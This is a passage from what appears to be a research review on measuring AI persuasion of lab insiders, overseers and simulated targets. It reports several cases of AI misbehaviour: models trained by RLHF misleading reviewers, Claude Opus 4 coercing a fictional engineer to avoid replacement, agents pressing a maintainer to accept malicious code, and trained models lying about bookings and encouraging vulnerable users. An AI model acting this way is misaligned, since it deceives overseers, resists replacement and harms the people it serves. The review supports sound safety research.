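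Monitoring after release covers all users, including people no trial would admit, but it finds harm only after it has happened. At present it mostly counts conversations. Shah and Morrin call for studies of whole populations, and one feasible kind would start from outcomes. Suppose researchers compare 200 people newly admitted with psychosis with 200 similar people who are well, and find that 30% of the first group and 15% of the second had used a chatbot heavily. The odds of heavy use would be about 2.4 times as high among the patients. That alone would not show that chatbots cause psychosis, because people often withdraw and stop sleeping as an illness begins, and may turn to a chatbot then. Patients could donate dated chat logs after recovery, which would help researchers determine whether the heavy use or the first symptoms came earlier.

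## Laboratory employees and overseers of AI systems

Chatbots have so many users that even a rare harm produces cases that doctors and companies can count, but an AI developer may employ only a few hundred people who can copy a model's weights or switch the model off. A persuader might need just one of them. Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* that an AI system working inside the company that built it might pursue its own aims by manipulating the employees who are supposed to control it. An outsider using a model as a tool could target the same people.

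Unlike survey participants, insiders and overseers are few, and each has a lot of leverage. They also know how the technology works, have had security training, and have colleagues who can check a decision. They may use the model every day for months and come to trust it because its work is good. The closest measurements come from employees who received fake phishing emails at work and from people who reviewed what an AI had written.

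### Technical knowledge and security training

People who work with computers all day and whose employer trains them to spot attacks ought to be hard to fool. Many companies test this by sending their staff simulated phishing emails. Anyone who clicks lands on a page that explains the trick, a practice called embedded training. Two studies assigned this training at random. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, studied a large company with businesses in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied a Californian hospital system.

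| | Lain and colleagues | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 14,733 | 19,789 |
| Duration | 15 months | 8 months |
| Emails per person | 8 | Usually 8 |
| Clicked at least once | 32% | 56% |
| Effect of embedded training | 3,593 clicks with training, 3,087 without | Click rate 1.7 points lower with training |

In the first study, the half of the staff assigned to training clicked more often than the other half and were more likely to then do something dangerous, such as entering a password. A false sense of safety may explain this. In a follow-up questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe.

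The hospital's staff also had to take a security course every year. Those who had finished it within the past month clicked on phishing emails about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before. The embedded training had little chance to work because over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. People who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, though people who finish training may be more careful to begin with. These results show that ordinary corporate training adds little. A developer could train a few hundred insiders much more intensively, but the phishing studies do not show how well that would work.

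Technical knowledge seems to protect less than one would expect. In the company study, office staff who used computers all day did not click significantly less than staff who rarely used them. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study of phishing training, relates susceptibility more to inattention than to lack of knowledge. The effect of warnings fits this explanation, since a short banner above a suspicious email cut clicks by almost two thirds. However, AI developers are full of specialised IT workers, and Lain and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to companies of that kind, such as software engineering firms.

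The hospital's figures suggest that a company would not remove most of the risk by finding the few gullible people and keeping them away from anything important. If everyone had been equally likely to click on a given email, about 65% would have clicked at least once. The actual figure was only somewhat lower, at 56%, so many of the clicks must have come from people who were usually careful.

Copying out a model's weights, though, takes several deliberate steps, which give a person more time to reconsider than clicking a phishing link does. Phishing rates therefore probably overstate how easily an employee would break a serious rule. They are a better guide to small lapses, such as approving a request without reading it.

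### Daily contact and earned trust

Overseers have to judge an AI system's work, often quickly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people did this before and after a model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that rewards answers people would approve of. They hired 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long text. Ten computer science and engineering students, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

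| Reviewers | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, model trained on general chat ratings | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Freelancers, model trained on ratings for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Student programmers | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models had barely improved at the tasks. The freelancers in the second row did worse than chance, since guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The models were small and are now old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the experiment showed that ordinary training can make a model's mistakes harder for people to catch.

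The reviewers in that experiment saw isolated answers, whereas an employee works with an agent on one task after another. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Looks Fine to Me*, which gave 36 programmers a coding agent and six Python tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The programmers knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

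The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results are better evidence for the value of technical knowledge than the phishing studies provide, but they concern knowledge of the work under review, and only seven of the programmers were advanced.

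The programmers fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the gap remained after an adjustment for difficulty. In separate interviews, some regular users of AI described a similar decline over a longer period, saying they checked carefully at first and less once the system had proved reliable.

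Checking less can be perfectly reasonable. If a check costs $c$, a missed error costs $C$, and the chance of an error is $p$, then checking pays only when

$$p > \frac{c}{C}$$

Suppose a check takes ten minutes and a missed error wastes five hours. Checking is then worthwhile if more than one result in 30 is wrong. After finding no errors in 100 results, an employee can use the rule of three to put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 3%. This is just under the threshold, so a sensible employee may well stop checking. The calculation assumes a steady error rate, so it fails for a system that deceives only on one important task. It also fails if the employee missed errors in the 100 results.

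Daily contact with AI systems may also reduce the knowledge that protects people. *Hedwig* (2026) includes a survey of 21 users of coding agents, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and twelve worried about losing their own understanding of the code.

Contact can also make people warier if they learn promptly about the system's mistakes. The quiz takers whom Claude deceived became less willing to follow its advice. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the programmers saw their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice could account for some of that rise. Still, a reasonable guess is that long contact raises susceptibility when errors stay hidden and lowers it when people find out about them.

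None of these reviewers faced an agent that argued for its work. The studies of doctors who deferred to AI advice have the same limitation.

### Colleagues who can check

The company in the first phishing study gave its staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. Office workers who used computers all day reported 22% of the simulated phishing emails, compared with 10% among staff who rarely used a computer and 8% among those who mostly used one specialised program. Technical experience was therefore associated with reporting the emails, though hardly with clicking on them. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email and at least 30% within half an hour.

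If ten such office workers received the same email and decided independently whether to report it, the chance that at least one would do so is $1 - 0.78^{10}$, or about 92%, compared with 22% for a single recipient. Colleagues are therefore a strong defence against a broad campaign but offer little protection to someone who faces a doubtful request alone.

People are also less likely to report something once they have gone along with it. Of the untrained employees who had entered a password or taken a similar risk, only 6% reported the email straight away. Most of the others had presumably not noticed anything wrong. An employee who had confided in an AI assistant for months might notice a problem but be too embarrassed to tell the security team.

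A second reviewer helps less than multiplying the average miss rate would suggest, because some defects are hard for everyone. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the programmers fixed the hidden defect 75% of the time in one task and 8% of the time in another. At those rates, a single reviewer would catch 42% of an equal mix of the two defects. Adding a second, independent reviewer would raise this to 66% if all defects were equally hard, but to only 55% for this mix, and most of that gain would come from the easier defect. The gain would be smaller still if both reviewers relied on the same assistant's summary.

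### Few people and high stakes

Insiders are few enough that a company can know each of them and notice when one is exhausted or angry, though their small number does not make any one of them easier or harder to persuade. It also limits what a test can establish, because the earlier calculation for a pool of 200 required nearly 12,000 refusals and no group of insiders is that large.

High leverage should make people more careful, and the interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues offer some support for this. Participants said they checked important work more closely than trivial work, but stopped checking when they were in a hurry. The study relied on only twelve people's descriptions of their own habits, and an employee of an AI developer may well face important decisions and a deadline on the same day. Fear of prison must deter most insiders from copying out a model, but researchers can't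 measure the size of that effect in experiments that offer crowdworkers a pound.

### An engineer who believed and a maintainer who refused

Two real events resemble the threat more closely than any of these experiments do. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that he believed the company's unreleased chatbot model, LaMDA, was sentient. He had talked to it at length as part of his job, testing whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language. Google rejected the claim, put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him the following month.

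The case shows that engineers are not immune: a technically trained employee of a leading AI company can form a belief about a model that his colleagues consider baseless, and act on it against his employer's wishes. But it does not show that LaMDA manipulated him. He may have brought the belief to the conversations and found agreement there, like some of the users in the clinical reports. He also argued for his belief openly, which is very different from secretly copying a model.

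His case also doesn't show how common such beliefs are. Other Google employees talked to LaMDA too, but his case is known because he went public. Any who reached the same conclusion and kept quiet are missing from the record.

The second event took place in July 2026, during a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, gave them internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It pressed the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

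This shows that an AI agent can try to persuade a real reviewer to approve something harmful without anybody asking it to deceive people, but it shows very little about how easily reviewers give in. For a single refusal, the calculation applied earlier to 200 refusals gives a 95% upper bound of 95% on the success rate. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that security specialists responded by warning about approval processes that depend on one person's judgement.

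The maintainer was also in a different position from a laboratory's overseer, because the agent making the request was unfamiliar and had no record of good work to rely on. If long contact lowers people's guard, the maintainer refused under the conditions that make refusing easiest.

Later tests examined the agent's behavior. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Anthropic restarted the run many times from one point in the transcript, and that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Mythos 5 attacked just as often when AISI told it that its target was a real person unconnected to the test, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, wholly in simulation. Astra completed a similar attack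 in about 29% of its runs, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

These tests measure propensity. Researchers can restart a model from a saved point a hundred times and count what it does, but they get only one answer from the maintainer.

### Who could stand in for insiders

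No substitute shares everything that might matter, so the choice depends on which difference a researcher wants to study.

| Proxy | What they share with the targets | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineers elsewhere | Technical knowledge, daily work with AI agents | Access to weights, and responsibility for the model |
| Security staff elsewhere | Security training, a habit of reporting | The ordinary trust of people in other jobs |
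| Current employees who consent to an exercise | Access, colleagues, contact with the model | Real danger, and some of the surprise |
| Former employees | Past access, knowledge of the company | Colleagues, present access, a job to lose |

Software engineers are the best proxy for overseers, because many already supervise coding agents at work and researchers can recruit hundreds of them. The test should last for weeks, since trust takes time to build. It should also cover more than the final decision to approve or reject an agent's work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that developers begin overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the work, and continue through ongoing verification. Engineers are a much weaker proxy for insiders who might steal from their laboratory, because they have nothing comparable to steal.

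Tests on security staff are informative mainly when the AI succeeds. If it can talk experienced security staff into a lapse, it can probably do the same to their less suspicious colleagues, but if it fails, those colleagues may still be at risk.

Current employees are the closest match to the real targets, which also makes them the hardest to test. If they consented in advance, as volunteers in phishing trials do, an AI could later try, without warning, to get them to approve a harmless dummy request. Realism can cause trouble even in routine exercises. For example, the company in the first phishing study cancelled one of its simulated emails because it confused staff.

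Small sample sizes are also a problem. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,100 people per group to detect a difference of 5 percentage points with 90% power. A developer with 200 insiders could put 100 in each of two groups. If 10% of the comparison group approved the dummy request, the experiment could reliably detect the AI's effect only if the AI raised approval to about 25%. It would be better to give many outside engineers and a few insiders the same task and compare their responses, as in the plan for junior and senior officials.

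Former employees can take part without putting a live system at risk. But some left because they distrusted the company, so they may be more receptive than current employees to a persuader who argues against it. Interviews may suit former employees better than experiments. They can describe how often colleagues approved requests without reading them, or what happened to people who raised an alarm, though confidentiality agreements may limit what they say.

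### When a developer tests its own staff

Only the developer can give researchers access to its insiders, and it has an interest in results showing that they resist persuasion. It could then go on using its model as planned, whereas evidence that staff can be persuaded would bring delay and expense. Its security team may have the opposite interest, because alarming results help justify a larger budget.

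The phishing studies show that a test can easily mislead even when nobody lies. At the hospital, the share of recipients who clicked ranged from 1.8% to 30.8% depending on the email, a far larger difference than the 1.7-point improvement from training. If a developer chose a weak approach, its staff would appear alert. A comparison group would show what the AI added to that approach, but could not correct for the approach being weak. Commercial interest has already affected this field. Lain and colleagues note that the phishing-training industry claimed improvements without reporting controlled experiments. Of the two large controlled studies that followed, one found a small benefit and the other found harm.

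Employees have their own reasons to distort the result. Someone whose manager asks for volunteers may not feel free to refuse, and someone who fears for their job will be on guard throughout the exercise. The hospital promised staff that their results would not affect their employment, and the outside researchers received only anonymous data. Ho and colleagues could rely on anonymity because nearly 20,000 people took part, but in a team of six, everyone would soon work out who had given in.

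Publishing a detailed account of what worked on which employees would help attackers, so a developer has a good reason to keep it secret. But outsiders cannot tell whether the developer is withholding it for that reason or to hide a bad result. An independent body could choose the scenarios, see the raw data and publish only the persuasion rates.

The natural place for such rates is a system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model. Dassanayake and colleagues cite a test from Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, in which the model tried to coerce an engineer in 84% of simulated scenarios to avoid being replaced. The engineer was fictional, so the test measured what the model would attempt, not whether a person would yield. A card for a test on real staff would need to include how many people took part, how long they had worked with the model, what the comparison group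 experienced, and how many of those who refused also told someone.

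## Simulated targets in place of people

The engineer whom Claude Opus 4 tried to coerce existed only in a script. Other tests replace the target with a second language model, which can reply. Cost is one reason. At £12 an hour, 600 15-minute conversations with crowdworkers cost about £1,800 in fees, and recruiting the workers takes time. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) describes an automated test that covers 600 topics in about ten minutes, so a developer could repeat it for every new version of a model.

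Researchers can also simulate targets they could not or should not recruit. No ethics board would let a chatbot try to persuade volunteers to join a terrorist group, and few government ministers would agree to fifty conversations. A language model can be used to simulate either kind of target repeatedly.

Simulated people have three different uses in this research, and each requires a different kind of realism.

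| Use | What researchers measure | What has to be realistic |
|---|---|---|
| A target who can be persuaded | Whether the target gives in | How the target responds to arguments and pressure |
| A partner who keeps the conversation going | What the persuader writes | Enough of the partner's replies to bring out the persuader's usual behaviour |
| A user who rates answers during training | What the model learns to do | Which answers the user rewards |

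### Models that persuade other models

OpenAI used simulated targets in two persuasion tests reported in its system cards. In MakeMePay, one model tries to talk another into handing over money. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword without noticing the manipulation. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, succeeded in 72% of its MakeMeSay attempts, more than any other model in the comparison.

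OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* rates the model "medium" for persuasion, the highest rating at which OpenAI's rules then allowed a release. Tests with simulated targets were part of the evidence on persuasion, alongside human ratings of arguments. They lost that formal role in April 2025, when OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework.

A success rate of 72% depends on both the persuader and the target, and the same persuader would score lower against a more suspicious target. A persuader can also score low because its safety training makes it refuse, and such a score doesn't measure how well it would persuade if someone removed that training. The target loses nothing by saying a harmless word, so the game leaves out the main reason a person would resist. Some press coverage nevertheless took a MakeMePay result to mean that OpenAI's o1 was about 20% more manipulative than GPT-4o.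 Kowal and colleagues object that such tests depend on language models being adequate stand-ins for human thinking, which many researchers dispute, and that the scenarios are often narrow and artificial.

### Testing willingness

The Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) comes from FAR.AI, the AI safety research organisation where Kowal works. It measures whether a model tries to persuade a simulated target, not whether the target's belief changes. The model under test, the persuader, receives instructions to convince a user of some statement. A second model, the persuadee, plays a user who starts out disagreeing, with a belief between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. After three rounds of conversation, a third model, the evaluator, classifies each of the persuader's messages as an attempt to persuade or not, and a separate check identifies refusals.

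APE has 100 topics in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control, and plainly harmful acts such as murder or human trafficking. The published results don't include the persuadee's beliefs. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025) explains that simulations cannot reliably model beliefs, and that an attempt that fails on one listener may work on a more vulnerable one. For example, an argument for violence that fails on GPT-4o might still influence a lonely 17-year-old.

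APE therefore measures propensity, and researchers can check its scoring without persuading anybody. Three of them labelled a sample of messages, and the evaluator agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time, but it could not judge how hard a model was trying. When the researchers asked persuaders for a particular intensity on a 100-step scale, the evaluator identified the right step about 2% of the time, little better than guessing. A high APE score shows that a model often tries to persuade, but not how skilfully it does so.

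The results exposed a gap in safety training. GPT-4o refused all 100 requests for direct help with the plainly harmful acts, but it tried to persuade someone else to commit them in 59 of 100 cases when the researchers told it to.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reports newer results. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the harmful acts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time when set to reason briefly and about 25% when set to reason at length. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 35% of the time. Removing two sentences from the instructions, including one that called the conversation a research study, lowered Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 75%. All three companies have since released newer models, so these figures may not apply to the models people use now.

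The category on human control bears most directly on insiders and overseers, since one of its statements is that the user should give the AI full access to a computer system. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracies and for undermining control only 15–20% of the time. But Kowal and colleagues had openly told the models to do this, and they acknowledge that a model that builds trust over months to avoid detection poses a different problem.

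Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro was more likely to attempt manipulation than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was better at manipulating. Kowal and colleagues reply that the average odds of belief change roughly doubled in Google's study with people, and that the study had too few participants to tell whether this was chance. APE could not settle the disagreement at any sample size, because it has no human participants whose beliefs could change.

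Outsiders can check APE with few resources. In a five-week project, Begmuratov (2026) ran APE's conspiracy topics on four open-weight models and found attempts to persuade in 85–100% of cases.

### Simulated users in training

In the third use, simulated users help train the model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small model that had already been through safety training. They let it talk to simulated users, had language models rate its answers as those users might, trained it on the good and bad ratings, and repeated the cycle.

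In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking.

Another setting resembled therapy. Some simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging them. Williams and colleagues call these users "gameable". The others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

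As a simplified example, suppose 98 out of 100 users reward only sound advice and the other two reward only encouragement. A model that always gives sound advice earns 98 good ratings, and one that always encourages earns 2. A model that tells the two kinds of user apart and responds accordingly earns all 100. Training for good ratings therefore favours the model that treats vulnerable people differently, even though nobody asked for that.

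This makes rare people even harder to study, because vulnerable users effectively talk to a different chatbot. A study of 10,000 people that included no vulnerable users would precisely measure the chatbot's good behavior toward everyone else but miss its bad behavior toward vulnerable users. Standard tests missed it too. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model's scores for sycophancy and toxic language were no different from the original model's.

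The remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

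Williams and colleagues tested no real users, but their argument holds even if the typical simulated user is unrealistic, provided that a small share of real people reward harmful answers and the model can tell who they are. Later evidence supports the first condition. Claude's users gave above-average approval to the conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as risky. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, and said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. But the updated model flattered users in general, and neither finding shows a released model singling out a vulnerable minority.

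### Whether simulated people change their minds like real ones

A simulated target is useful only if it responds to persuasion roughly as people do. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this with old posts from r/changemyview, a forum where users mark the replies that changed their minds. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't. Eight language models then played the poster and judged each reply separately.

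The models agreed with the real posters only slightly. The measure was Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because exactly half of the replies had succeeded, kappa has a simple form here:

$$\kappa = 2 \times (\text{share of correct judgements}) - 1$$

The best model was therefore right about 59% of the time and the worst about 54%, where tossing a coin would give 50%.

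Models with similar error rates could also make opposite errors. The published figures imply that GLM-4.7 found about 33% of replies persuasive and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 80%, when the true figure was 50%. A developer who tested one persuader on both would get very different success rates from the same arguments. Checking one simulated target against another would not help much, because the models agreed with each other considerably more than with people.

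The models also responded to different features of an argument than real posters did. The posters were more often persuaded by replies that brought in new content, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. Underweighting emotional appeals is a particular problem for tests of manipulation, which often works through fear or guilt. A developer might conclude that a model's emotional appeals were harmless because the simulated target didn't respond to them.

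Some of the disagreement may not come from flaws in the models. A poster may have overlooked a good reply, which would then appear in the records as a failure. People would probably also struggle to guess which argument changed a particular stranger's mind. An evaluator who wants only an average needs less accuracy about each person, because errors about individuals can cancel out.

The evidence on averages is more encouraging. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared simulated voters with human participants on the same topics. The simulated voters were easier to persuade, but the pattern across persuader models was similar. If that holds generally, simulation could rank persuaders even though it overstates their effects. The ranking could still be wrong when persuaders differ in style. The forum results suggest that simulated targets would underrate a model that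 relies on emotional appeals and overrate one that relies on citing authorities.

Simulated answers that match real ones on average may also fail to match those of unusual people. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) notes earlier findings that simulated populations don't capture the full variation among real people, overall or within subgroups. Asking a model to play 10,000 people may therefore produce 10,000 fairly similar answers and miss the one person in 500 whom a fraudster is looking for.

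### How the simulated person affects the persuader

This problem can also affect APE and similar tests, even though they score only the persuader, because a persuader responds to what its partner writes. In a study of Gemini 3 Pro, Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics in conversations about public policy with real and simulated participants.

| Instructions to the model | Replies with a manipulative tactic, real participants | Replies with a manipulative tactic, simulated participants |
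|---|---|---|
| Use manipulative tactics | 30.3% | 64.5% |
| Pursue the goal, no tactics specified | 8.8% | 22.3% |

The researchers suggest that the difference probably arises because simulated participants interact differently from real ones. Their four types of simulated participant were either well or poorly informed and inclined either to accept or to resist advice, and perhaps these clear-cut characters gave the model more chances to use its tactics. The model's instructions may also explain the difference, because with no real person at risk, the researchers could prompt the model more adversarially than in the human studies.

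The scoring also adds uncertainty. Another language model counted the tactics, and it was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set chosen to include difficult ones.

A smaller comparison within APE better isolates the effect of the simulated user. When Kowal and colleagues changed only the simulated user, from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro, refusals by GPT-4o as the tested model fell from 28% to 19% on the harmful topics. Most of its responses were attempts to persuade in either case, so the main conclusion holds. But a developer that had promised to keep refusals above 25% would meet that threshold only with GPT-4o as the simulated user.

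### Simulated users in crisis

Simulation is especially attractive for studying people with delusions, whom researchers can seldom test directly. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung et al., 2025) uses 16 scripted 12-turn conversations in which a user's delusion gradually deepens. Across eight models, the chatbots offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one, and they did worse when the user's beliefs were implicit. Spiral-Bench (2025) instead has a language model play a suggestible user, who can react to what the chatbot writes.

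A scripted user says the same thing to every chatbot, which makes comparisons fair, but the user's condition keeps worsening even if the chatbot gives excellent advice. A role-played user can improve or deteriorate, but how it changes depends on how the simulating model portrays a deluded person. If the instructions describe the user as suggestible, the user's acceptance of the chatbot's claims mostly reflects those instructions.

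Both tests can show that a chatbot endorses a delusion even if the simulation is imperfect, and this is worth knowing before release. But they can't estimate how many users would become ill, or whether a fall in endorsements from 40% to 20% would prevent any harm. Test writers also base their scripted scenarios mainly on published cases and clinical experience, so a chatbot could pass every scenario and still fail with a kind of user nobody has described.

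### Validation without human data

Experts can read a simulated conversation and judge whether it sounds like a patient or a minister. This is a reasonable first check, but a simulated target can sound like the real person without responding to persuasion the same way. To validate the target, researchers need to know that it changes its position when the real person would.

Some data exist for testing simulated officials. Researchers could give simulated Brazilian mayors the same trial results that Hjort and colleagues showed to real ones, and see whether the simulated mayors change their estimates by similar amounts and vary as widely. Unpublished results would make a better test, because the language model's training data may include the published study and the model may just reproduce its findings. Even a close match would validate only the simulated mayors' response to a trial result,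 which is very different from a response to weeks of conversation with an assistant that has an agenda.

For patients, donated chat logs could serve a similar purpose. Researchers could give a simulation the first half of a log and check whether it predicts the patient's responses in the second half. But this would test the simulation only on replies the chatbot actually gave. The logs can't show what the patient would have done if the chatbot had urged him to take his medicine, which is what a safety test most needs to establish.

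There is almost no data on real insiders to compare simulated ones with. The simulating model also has its own safety training, and may refuse to copy secret weights because it has learned not to help with theft. The simulated employee would then look incorruptible, but the refusal would not be evidence of how real employees behave. A model trained to be agreeable might instead approve any request.

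An evaluator might try to correct a simulation with data from another group. Suppose a chatbot moves simulated crowdworkers by 15 points, real crowdworkers by 10, and simulated officials by 6. Scaling the officials' result by the crowdworkers' ratio of real to simulated movement predicts 4 points for real officials, while subtracting the crowdworkers' 5-point gap predicts 1. Both corrections assume that the simulation misrepresents officials in the same way as crowdworkers, which the evaluator cannot test with data on crowdworkers.

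A sounder approach combines many simulated people with a few real members of the target group. Let $Y$ be a real person's response and $S$ the response of a simulation based on that person's background. Researchers test a small random sample of the group, simulate the whole group, and calculate

$$\hat{Y} = \bar{Y}_{\text{tested}} + b\left(\bar{S}_{\text{all}} - \bar{S}_{\text{tested}}\right)$$

where each bar denotes an average and $b$ sets how much weight the simulation gets. If the tested officials happen to be ones the simulation considers unusually stubborn, the formula raises the estimate. A bad simulation doesn't bias the result (apart from a small error if researchers estimate $b$ from the same sample), because the real responses anchor it.

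The gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between simulated and real responses. With the best choice of $b$ and a large group to simulate, testing $n$ people becomes as informative as testing $n/(1-\rho^2)$. At a correlation of 0.8, testing 100 officials would be as informative as testing about 278. The best model in the forum study had a correlation of roughly 0.18, which would raise the equivalent number from 100 to only about 103. Simulated responses might match real ones better on other tasks, but researchers would have to test some real officials to find out.

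A developer may be unable to recruit even 100 real insiders, but it can still use simulation to prepare a test on staff. For example, it could try fifty versions of a dummy request on simulated engineers to find ones that are confusing or that the persuader refuses to pursue. It should be more cautious about discarding a version because the simulated engineers resisted it, since real engineers might not.
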